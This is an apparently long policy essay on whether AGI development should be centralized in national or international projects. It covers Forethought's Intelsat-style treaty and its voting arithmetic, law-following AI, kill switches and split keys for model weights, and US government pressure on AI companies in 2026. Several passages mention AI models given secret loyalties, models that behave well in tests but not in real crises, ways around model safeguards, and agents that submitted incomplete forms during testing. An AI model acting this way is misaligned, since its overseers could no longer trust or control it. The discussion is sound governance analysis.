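Compulsory sales conflict with one of the main reasons for centralizing, which was to protect the weights from theft. Each buyer would give thieves another place to steal a model only slightly older than the best. In *Cut Off*, Leicht points out that many countries have not begun to consider how to secure their data centres. He considers distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, a more pressing problem. It requires only ordinary access to the other model, not stolen weights. He cites reports that distillation partly explains how companies such as China's DeepSeek stay only six to nine months behind the leaders.

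Strict secrecy also has drawbacks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that treating access to frontier AI as a security matter leaves almost everyone outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say in the consequences. A national project that restricted access for good security reasons could create the imbalance that Forethought's measures were meant to prevent.

A government might share the models with a group smaller than the whole public. *Model access for third parties* suggests academics, people who build defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and perhaps government safety institutes. It adds that things would probably go better if the public had access similar to the insiders'. Selected outsiders could examine a model for hidden loyalties and prepare defences against its abuse, with less risk of theft than a public release. But the project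 could pick people unlikely to cause trouble, so it would be better for Congress or the courts to choose them.

*Position* (2025) proposes a less demanding measure, requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models. It cites evidence that safety methods developed on small models can carry over to large ones. These releases would help outside researchers at little risk, but they would hardly reduce the project's lead, and they would not reveal a secret loyalty that insiders had put only in the large model.

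### Who would enforce the rules?

A central project might ignore all these rules once it had enormous power, and Forethought says it has seen no plan nearly strong enough to prevent that. The project would sell access because the law required it to, whereas a company with close competitors sells access because its customers would otherwise go elsewhere. Forethought calls the first limit a matter of policy and the second a matter of competitive survival, and expects the first to be easier to abandon.

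Competing companies would not necessarily sell access to their AI. One commenter on the note imagined five equally advanced companies, each of which would have to spend $10 million before it could sell access. A single seller would earn $100 million, but if several sold, competition would wipe out the profit and each would lose its $10 million. All five might therefore hold back and punish any company that didn't. The commenter thought this was unlikely in practice, since the setup costs might be low and the first company to sell would have an advantage. But companies might also keep their AI to themselves if it was worth more to them as a research tool than as a product, and a company far ahead of its rivals would feel little pressure from them.

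Competition also depends on policy, because a government that can set up a national project can merge the competitors. But competition is harder to remove than a project's rules about the use of its own AI. Merging several large companies takes months, happens in public and lets their owners go to court. A project with no competitors could break one of its rules in an afternoon, and outsiders might never find out.

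So it matters what outsiders would still have if the project broke a rule. They would have nothing if it cut off access through its servers, and a legal complaint if it ignored the Board. If it stopped selling weights, buyers would keep the models they already had, though these would become less useful as the project's own models improved. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the project's advantage would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold in the year after the last sale. At tenfold a month, that would take a month. The sales would give Congress, the courts and the army some time to respond with help from fairly good AI, if they noticed the breach quickly and agreed to act.

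### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another approach is to put the limit into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build agents that obey the law even when their users tell them not to. It treats AI agents that act for governments as especially dangerous without this limit, because they may be much more willing than people to carry out unlawful orders.

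A Lawfare article uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user but indifferent to the law. Human henchmen may hesitate because they fear prison, but an AI has no such fear and might be better at the crime. The article's example, from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, is a president who orders Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune from prosecution, but an AI that took over their work would refuse only if someone had built it to.

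Such an AI would prevent the act, whereas courts usually deal with it afterwards, which might be too late if the act was a coup. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* also argues that law is a better standard than morality for this purpose, because law comes from a small number of recognized sources, its prohibitions are usually more precise, and there are established ways to settle disputes about its meaning.

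If a president's lawyers said an order was legal and other lawyers disagreed, a court might need months to decide, but a law-following AI would have to act or refuse at once. It could refuse to do anything irreversible until the court ruled, but in a war this might be disastrous. The AI might also obey the order in *AI 2027* to make its successors loyal to the chief executive, since that order would probably be legal unless legislators had already banned secret loyalties.

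Human command alone does not fill these gaps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in government and defence, says that military AI must operate within a responsible chain of human command, but also that an autonomous system might have to act without communications or faster than a commander could intervene. A chain of command establishes who may instruct the AI and who answers for the result, but in the United States it ends with the president, so it does not by itself prevent a president from abusing the AI's power.

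Records of conversations with the AI could help restrain the person at the top. A real project could go beyond the shared records in *AI 2027* and send copies of every conversation to inspectors in another branch of government, so that no official could secretly ask the AI how to rig an election. The inspectors would need enough staff, or a trusted AI of their own, to find one such request among millions. They would also need a way to know that the project wasn't running another copy of the model without keeping records.

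### Proving that the promise will hold

The people who train an AI to refuse illegal orders can also remove that training. A project might show Congress a law-following model while its leaders used an unrestricted version. Even a sincere project might fail, because an AI that behaves well in tests is not guaranteed to do so in a real crisis. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) treats the technical feasibility of law-following AI as a separate question from whether the idea makes sense in law, and O'Keefe and his colleagues call their own account of it only a first step.

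*Law-Following AI 3* explains why this would also make the project's promises less valuable to others. A company or state can keep an agreement only through the people and machines that act for it. If it can't convince others that its AI agents will comply, they will be reluctant to sign. The essay's main example is a deal between two leading AGI companies to split their profits, but it also mentions agreements on democratic control of AGI. A national project would have the same problem with its own citizens. Its leaders could sincerely promise to hand over control after an election, but voters would have no way to check whether its AI would comply.

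Special chips might provide some of the missing proof. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to develop chips that would block forbidden computations, so that countries could check one another's compliance with a treaty. The same chips could restrain a national project, for example by blocking the retraining of its models unless Congress and a court had both supplied digital keys. One report she cites estimates that researchers could build convincing prototypes in about 18 months, and another says that chip-based controls might take several years to develop and deploy. The chips would have to be in the project's data centres before its AI could help it design and manufacture replacements.

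## Would an international project share power or concentrate it further?

Chips that needed keys from Congress and a court would still leave the rest of the world relying on American institutions. An international project could give some of the keys to other governments. How much that would matter depends on how powerful the project became. *AGI and World Government*, the Forethought note on what a decisive lead could do, describes an extreme case in which the first AGI project becomes a world government in all but name. This would take four things:

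1. The developers solve alignment well enough that their AGI follows a written set of principles.
2. The project's governing board has the last word on those principles, including how to read them in unclear cases and whether to change them.
3. A large intelligence explosion quickly turns the AGI into a superintelligence, without much help from anyone outside the project.
4. Nobody outside stops the project in time.

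The board would then control systems that might run almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly or disarm other powers without bloodshed.

Slow progress would prevent this, as would rivals soon catching up. Other countries could also threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until the leader shared its model weights. A private company is the least likely to become a world government because its own government could take it over, whereas a national project has no government above it. A coalition of governments would be even harder for outsiders to restrain, since it would have more armies, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer strong countries outside.

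Adding members therefore spreads power within the project but makes the project stronger relative to everyone else. If Forethought's scenario is right, the rules on who may join and how members vote would in effect be a constitution for the world, even if their drafters thought they were setting up a research consortium.

### Who should be on the board?

Forethought compares four arrangements, and the table gives the main points for and against each as a way of governing AGI.

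| Who runs the project | What would limit abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A UN-led body | Most countries would have a say | The Security Council could deadlock, and the United States would probably not give up so much power |
| One state | Its own courts, legislature and elections | No other country could overrule it |
| Private companies | Their government, and competition between them | A chief executive or a few large shareholders could end up with political power |
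| A coalition led by the United States | The votes of allied governments | Decisions would be slower, secrets harder to keep, and most of humanity left out |

Forethought tentatively thinks the possibility of a world government counts in favour of a coalition of democracies, though its analysis doesn't weigh this against every other consideration. Part of its case is that a government representing a hundred million citizens instead of one ruler represents a hundred million times as many people, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases the number only about tenfold.

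Counting this way makes excluding more than seven billion people seem minor. It is more reasonable if the aim is to include a wide range of moral views, because each extra person adds fewer new ones. But even a very large group can hold a narrow range of views, and a few rich democracies might lack some that are common elsewhere.

Forethought also worries that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the share was lower but still substantial, at 31 percent.

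Voting by population would be risky after AGI, because a country might create millions of digital citizens to outvote the others. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore prefers to set fixed voting weights based roughly on each country's size, though it concedes that these could become very unrepresentative as populations changed.

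### What the United States gave up in 1964

The philosopher William MacAskill, who works at Forethought, thinks a coalition could copy Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members invested money, earned a return and paid for the service they used. They had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Forethought describes the equivalent for AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project.

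Each member's share of the vote depended on how much it used the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American vote, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

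The United States could have built the network alone. It brought in partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a purely American system would have been less effective propaganda. The United States would need allies more for AGI, because making advanced chips requires Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

The United States promised to renegotiate in return for control at the start. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40 percent and required COMSAT to hand over management. The founders had expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position later. In an AGI project, the allies' position might weaken instead. They could bargain with their chip equipment beforehand, but the United States might no longer need it afterwards. Forethought accepts that a country whose dominance was growing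 might be less willing to give up influence later.

Intelsat also lost its near-monopoly to outside competitors, first domestic and regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001. Intelsat could not use its satellites to stop them, whereas a project with a superintelligence might be able to stop all of its competitors.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill set out his preferred design, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, a higher bar than most writers set. He tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives he considers feasible, and says many of his details are surely wrong. He has become more hesitant since writing the note, partly because he now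 thinks an intelligence explosion might be milder than he had expected. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes most of this work as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and says it does not currently plan to pursue this line of research.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner but, like supporters of a national project, wants a lead large enough to allow pauses.

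Members would need the project's approval to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, and would have to let inspectors check that the model could not do much AI research. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty to halt AI development would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of that limit.

Countries that did not join but obeyed the training limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and the members would replace it with a permanent agreement.

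Ownership would determine votes:

| Owner | Share of the project | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries can, but companies cannot |

The project would divide half of the 10 percent equally among countries and half according to population. If every country qualified, India, the most populous, would get about 0.9 percent. A board seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment, so even India would have to buy more shares to get one.

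### Could America change whom the AI obeys?

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty and setting limits on the AI's principles. MacAskill wants those limits to forbid loyalty to any one country or person.

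Suppose a president wants to remove that ban. If every share carries a vote, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short of the two-thirds majority it needs. The support of all eight other founders would bring it to 67 percent, which is barely enough. It could also pass the change without any of them by winning over the later investors, which would bring it to 75 percent. Opponents would need more than a third of the votes to block the change. The other founders and the later investors together have enough, with 38 percent, but the other founders and the countries in good standing have only 25 percent.

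The outcome changes if companies buy the 23 percent, because they cannot vote. The draft does not specify whether shares without votes still count towards the total. If they don't, the total falls to 77 percent of the shares, and the American stake rises from 52 to 67.5 percent, enough for the president to make every major decision alone. The same would be true at the start, when only the founders held shares.

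In explaining the design, MacAskill says two thirds of the founders must also agree to any major decision, but his treaty text omits this rule. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of five others, however many votes it had. Any four could block a decision, even Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, which together have only about 90 million people. Unless the final treaty included this rule, the allies might have no veto.

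Even then, the list of major decisions omits what the AI works on inside the project before deployment, which could include finding weaknesses in other countries' computer networks. A general safety policy needs two thirds of the vote, and the allies could insist that it cover such work. If it doesn't, an American majority could direct that work.

### Switches and shares of a key

A country that had just built a superintelligence might ignore the votes, so Forethought's design also includes physical checks. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If it proved technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds agreed.

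Any six of the nine founders could use the split key to decrypt the model, so the United States' eight allies could unlock it without American consent. The key also protects the weights less well while the model is running, because a data centre normally needs them unencrypted. Soldiers could seize the building before anyone shut the model down. Hardware that hides the weights from the building's owner would help.

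Giving nine governments a switch each creates a risk that one of them will shut the project down without good reason. If each had a 5 percent chance a year of doing so, the chance that at least one would in a given year is about 37 percent. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce this risk, but it would also make it easier for the United States to prevent a shutdown by pressuring a few allies. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept such switches anyway. He suggests letting each founding country own some of the chips and destroy only its own.

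MacAskill thinks the United States might still join because its allies would share the cost and it would get first claim on scarce chips and foreign researchers. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, supply China instead, or build a rival together, as European countries did with Airbus. These threats would be more believable if governments expected an intelligence explosion, but he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case money would matter more than threats.

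He also argues that the threats need not be very believable because his terms require little of the United States. But such terms also do little to restrain it, and each addition that would make the allies' veto harder to ignore gives an American president another reason to build AGI without them.

### A consortium and several CERNs

The idea of an international project predates MacAskill's version. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere else, and the institution would share its benefits with all members. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build more capable ones only if it succeeded. *Taking control* (2023) also gives the consortium the job of preventing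 others from developing AGI illegally.

Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal would create a stricter monopoly than MacAskill's, with fewer rules about who controls it. They want many countries to take part in the ban but only a few to take part in the most advanced research, and they don't specify how members would vote. Scientists would work in separate compartments, have their private lives monitored, and sign secrecy agreements they could be imprisoned for breaking. These restrictions would make theft less likely, but they would also make it hard for most member states to find out whether the consortium was misusing its AI. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider replacing the single site with fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They suggest this mainly to speed up safety research, but the laboratories could also check one another's work.

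Other proposals borrow the name of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House notes that CERN's founders set it up in 1954 for fundamental research on a scale no single country could afford. CERN has the world's largest particle collider because colliders are expensive, and no treaty stops anyone else from building one. The phrase "CERN for AI" therefore doesn't specify whether a project would be a monopoly, and people use it for very different plans.

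Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who first suggested a CERN for AI in 2017, favours one for AI safety. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian project. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described a version that would conduct all frontier training runs in one facility and share the resulting models under the supervision of a separate international agency. In Europe, "CERN for AI" often means a way to compete. The think tank CFG calls for one in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* so that the European Union can catch up with the United States and China, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has embraced the idea. The Commission's initiatives fall far short of it, according to Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

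Two other proposals divide the work among several institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes one body to widen access to cutting-edge AI and a separate one to do safety research, and neither job requires a monopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an American-led partnership of allies and companies with national regulation, an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty.

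| Proposal | Would it have a monopoly on frontier development? |
|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes, worldwide |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, with a separate agency supervising it |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Yes, if enough countries join or stay in good standing |
| Brundage | Only if all the leading countries and companies join |
| Marcus | No, since safety research doesn't need one |
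| CFG | No, because it would be one more competitor |

Some leaders of AI companies like the idea of working together, at least in principle. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all the other companies agreed to one. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records that he answered "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near. A joint laboratory that companies entered voluntarily could also lose them if one decided to go ahead alone, which is why the stricter proposals include a ban.

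### Vetoes inside, no rivals outside

Rendall and colleagues, like Davidson and Hadshar, think an American monopoly could empower a domestic dictator. A coalition offers some protection against this. A president who had overcome Congress and the courts would still face several foreign governments that he could not dismiss and that held votes, data centres and parts of the key. An international project would also be more legitimate than a national one because more governments would have agreed to it.

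An international project that achieved a worldwide monopoly on AGI would remove the outside powers that might otherwise resist an American president who tried to use it to dominate the world. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a president tries this. If the project is national, and other countries would stop half of such attempts, the chance of domination is 5 percent. If the project is an international monopoly, only its members can stop him. The chance falls to 3 percent if their vetoes would work 70 percent of the time, but rises to 7 percent if they would work only 30 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that the international project is safer only if its internal checks are more reliable than the outside ones it replaces. They leave out another advantage of internal checks, which is that outside powers might be able to stop a president only by going to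 war.

Vetoes also don't protect people whose governments lack them. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's design have a combined population of about 760 million, roughly 9 percent of humanity. They could agree to keep most of the wealth from AI or to dictate terms to everyone else. The other 91 percent would have only the treaty's promise about sovereignty to protect them, and the same founders would interpret and enforce it. China could refuse to rely on that promise and build its own AGI, which would restore an outside check but also restart the race that the monopoly was meant to end.

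The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1946, when the Americans presented the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. Rendall and colleagues expect an international AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles. They add that better algorithms will probably weaken any limits on training in the long run, a problem the treaty by Scher and colleagues also faces.

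An international project could leave outsiders with more power by monopolizing fewer abilities. Another note in Forethought's series argues that such a project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Countries and companies outside the project could then have good AI of their own to help them monitor it. The note leaves open whether developers can separate these abilities, and an AI that reasons well enough to advise a government may already be able to do a good deal of AI research.

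## Can a government centralize control over AI without a single project?

Supporters of a national or international project want one organization to develop AGI. But a government can gain a good deal of control over AI companies while they stay separate and private. It can buy shares in them, attach conditions to its contracts, order them to serve it first in an emergency, forbid them to release a model, or decide who gets chips. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis called this "soft nationalization" and thought it more likely than an outright takeover.

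Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that the nationalization of AI has already begun, because governments are doing all these things. His standard is loose. It includes subsidies, so it would also imply that many countries nationalized farming long ago. A more useful question is what each lever lets officials make a company do, and who could stop them. The table gives rough answers for the United States.

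| Lever | What officials can compel | Who can challenge them |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | Nothing, if the shares carry no votes. With enough votes, they can choose the directors | Other shareholders, the courts, and Congress if it controls the money |
| Procurement | Nothing directly, but a company that refuses the terms can lose the contract and other defence business | The company, by refusing or suing |
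| Defense Production Act | Filling government orders before anyone else's, and perhaps more | The company in court, and Congress, which has to renew most of the act periodically |
| Export and release controls | Suspending access to a model | The company, though courts have little room to review such decisions, and Congress |
| Allocation of computing power | Conditions on the use of public computers, and on chip sales abroad | Congress, which funds the computers and writes the export laws |

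### A model that needed permission

President Trump began his term by removing constraints on AI. Fifteen months later, in May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The change followed Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company had withheld it from the public.

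In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and was available to a smaller group of users. Officials worried that people could get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received a detailed written justification.

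The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, instead of trying to sort its users by nationality. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

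The government lifted the export controls within weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No statute required a company to get approval before selling a model, but Axios' *AI+ Government* described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could extend to other laboratories.

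One letter from a cabinet secretary was enough to take a leading model off the market for a few weeks. Anthropic could have sued, but export control law exempts such decisions from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face. A lawsuit would probably also have taken longer than the shutdown did.

The letter's reach was still limited. It showed that officials could stop a release, but not that they could direct a company's research. Anthropic did not have to build anything, hand over the model weights or stop training. Its older models remained available, and Axios had reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos.

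In August, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models but did not publish it. After what happened in June, companies might hesitate to decline the framework even though it is voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily object to its rules without seeing them.

### A customer with other weapons

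The Pentagon had tried a different approach in February 2026. It was already using Anthropic's Claude and wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials reportedly threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the military.

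The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is too risky to use. The Pentagon chose the second, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

So nobody found out how far the Defense Production Act goes. The act lets a president allocate scarce materials and require businesses to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. It is much less clear that a president could use it to make a company retrain a model or sell a version that the company has never offered. President Biden had used the act more modestly in a 2023 order, which made developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order.

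An outright seizure would be even harder. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. To take over an AI company, a president would probably need a new law, though a supportive Congress could pass one.

The dispute also tested the idea that rival companies make abuse harder. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to hold to the same two limits. This is some support for Davidson and Hadshar, who expect experts at competing companies to speak up. But the Pentagon could also turn to another company. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the breakdown, though it said its contract contained similar protections.

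Competition can weaken a company's power to refuse. Suppose a government wants one of five developers to do something improper, and each has a one-in-four chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 76 percent. These numbers are invented, and a government-owned developer might be more likely to agree than any of the five. Even if one agreed, the other four would still have AI of about the same quality, which Congress, the courts or the press could use.

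American policy now favours this arrangement. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a national security memorandum directs the military and intelligence agencies to use models from several companies and rely less on any one of them. This protects the government if a supplier fails or overcharges, but it would also make it easier to replace a supplier that refuses a request on principle.

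### Public computers

The Genesis Mission sounds more like a national AGI project than anything else the administration has done. Trump's executive order of November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI to do research. But the mission is a public science programme that runs alongside the frontier developers. The order did not close or merge any company, and it gave the department no authority over those developers.

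A government that owns computers can ask for something in return for their use. Kalash gives the example of India, which provides AI companies with public computing power and reportedly may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. This approach gives a government the most influence over companies that have few chips of their own. The leading American developers build or rent enormous data centres, so offering them time on a government supercomputer would give officials little influence over them.

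The US government has more control over exported chips. Since January 2026 it has approved certain chip sales to China case by case and required a share of the proceeds, by one estimate 15 to 20 percent (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026).

### Should the public own part of the companies?

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. Ten months later, Trump said it might do the same with leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reported that Anthropic was staying out of it. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of a 5 percent government stake in each leading company. Altman had also said that AGI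 might be better as a government project, but a 5 percent stake would be very different from such a project.

Kalash thinks small public stakes in AI companies could give citizens a share of the profits, while the companies would look more legitimate and might avoid harsher measures later. He wants the shares to carry few or no votes, and he wants an independent fund to hold them instead of the department that regulates or buys from the companies. Any board members would have a narrow financial mandate. A company with a public shareholder would get no special treatment in contracts, no protection from lawsuits or competition law, and no promise of a bailout.

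His main worry is that companies would use the shares to get lenient regulation. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a new safety rule would reduce its value by a tenth. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion on paper by introducing the rule. If it owned half the company, as Senator Sanders proposes, it would lose $50 billion. A separate fund would keep the money partly separate from the regulators, but the president would still know that strict rules reduced the fund's value.

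Ackerman wants to go much further. He argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction, and that oligarchs should not control it while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. He attacks Anthropic for suggesting that regulators should block a model if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he describes as permission to harm up to 50. This reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make everything below it legal. But his complaint about who decides is serious, since nobody elected the people who run these companies and most of those affected cannot remove them.

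Aschenbrenner, who worried mainly about China, made a similar comparison with weapons and reached a similar conclusion. In both cases the president would end up with more power. Ackerman's argument is strongest if elections, Congress and the courts can control a president better than competition and regulation can control a chief executive. Someone who doubts that has reason to hesitate before accepting the argument, even if they share Ackerman's opinion of the companies.

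Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, opposes government control of AI. He has long defended what he calls permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that they would cause serious harm. The June order is a good example of what he objects to, because it made a company stop selling a product until officials were satisfied. His principle works well when people can repair the damage, but is less reassuring for the disasters that worry AI safety researchers.

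Another option is a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions without a large stake. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions proposals to give governments such a veto when public safety is threatened. This would give a power like the one Lutnick used in June a clearer basis, since the company's rules could define what the veto covered. But if officials alone decided what threatened public safety, the veto could cover almost anything.

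Kim's own precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to take over a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and Congress turned him down. The TVA eventually ran the dam and supplied cheap power to the region, while private companies kept selling electricity elsewhere in the country. A similar public AI developer would compete with private ones instead of replacing them.

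Governments can also influence companies without owning shares, and arguments about shares can distract from this. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. Trump had said publicly that Huang was vital to America's lead over China. The government owned no stake in Nvidia at the time, though Trump told a newspaper the next day that it was "probably not too late" to take one. If the allegation is true, capping the votes on a government's shares would not have prevented the White House from influencing the board.

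### A force with few powers of its own

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same legal definition as the old one for now, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The official names that followed therefore mislead anyone who takes superintelligence to mean AI far beyond human ability. In November, for example, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI office had a new name but that its programmes and contracts continued as before.

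On the day of that order, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk signed a one-page White House accord on safety. The accord had no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

In early December, officials met the companies, which agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same day, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make the commitments more definite than they were on the original page, but a company that misses a deadline still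 faces no legal penalty.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of technology and the director of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no budget or statutory authority, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says it will not function as a research laboratory. Its main job is to recommend, within 120 days, what the government should do.

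At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a study of risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and of control over AI models, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which both already had the power to do.

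MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering whether AI developers should have to report incidents, which would be a new obligation. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Mandatory reporting would give officials more information about what the companies were doing, but no power to decide what the companies built.

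Still, the force's leaders have powers in their other jobs that the force lacks. The FTC chairman, for instance, runs the force's law-enforcement committee while his agency investigates OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can legally reject the force's advice, but it might hesitate to do so if the chairman's agency could soon sue it.

The Justice Department's task force centralizes more decisions. It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges or settle a case involving AI, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. This could stop different offices from contradicting one another, but it could also make it easier for political appointees to protect a favoured company or put more pressure on another.

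Congress could object to all of this. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. After the November elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would investigate the AI companies' conduct.

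### Is this a centralized project?

No. As of early December 2026, the United States has no centralized AGI project. Several competing companies train frontier models, and neither the Genesis Mission nor the Super Intelligence Force has taken over that work. The American measures fall well short of centralization as Davidson and Hadshar define it.

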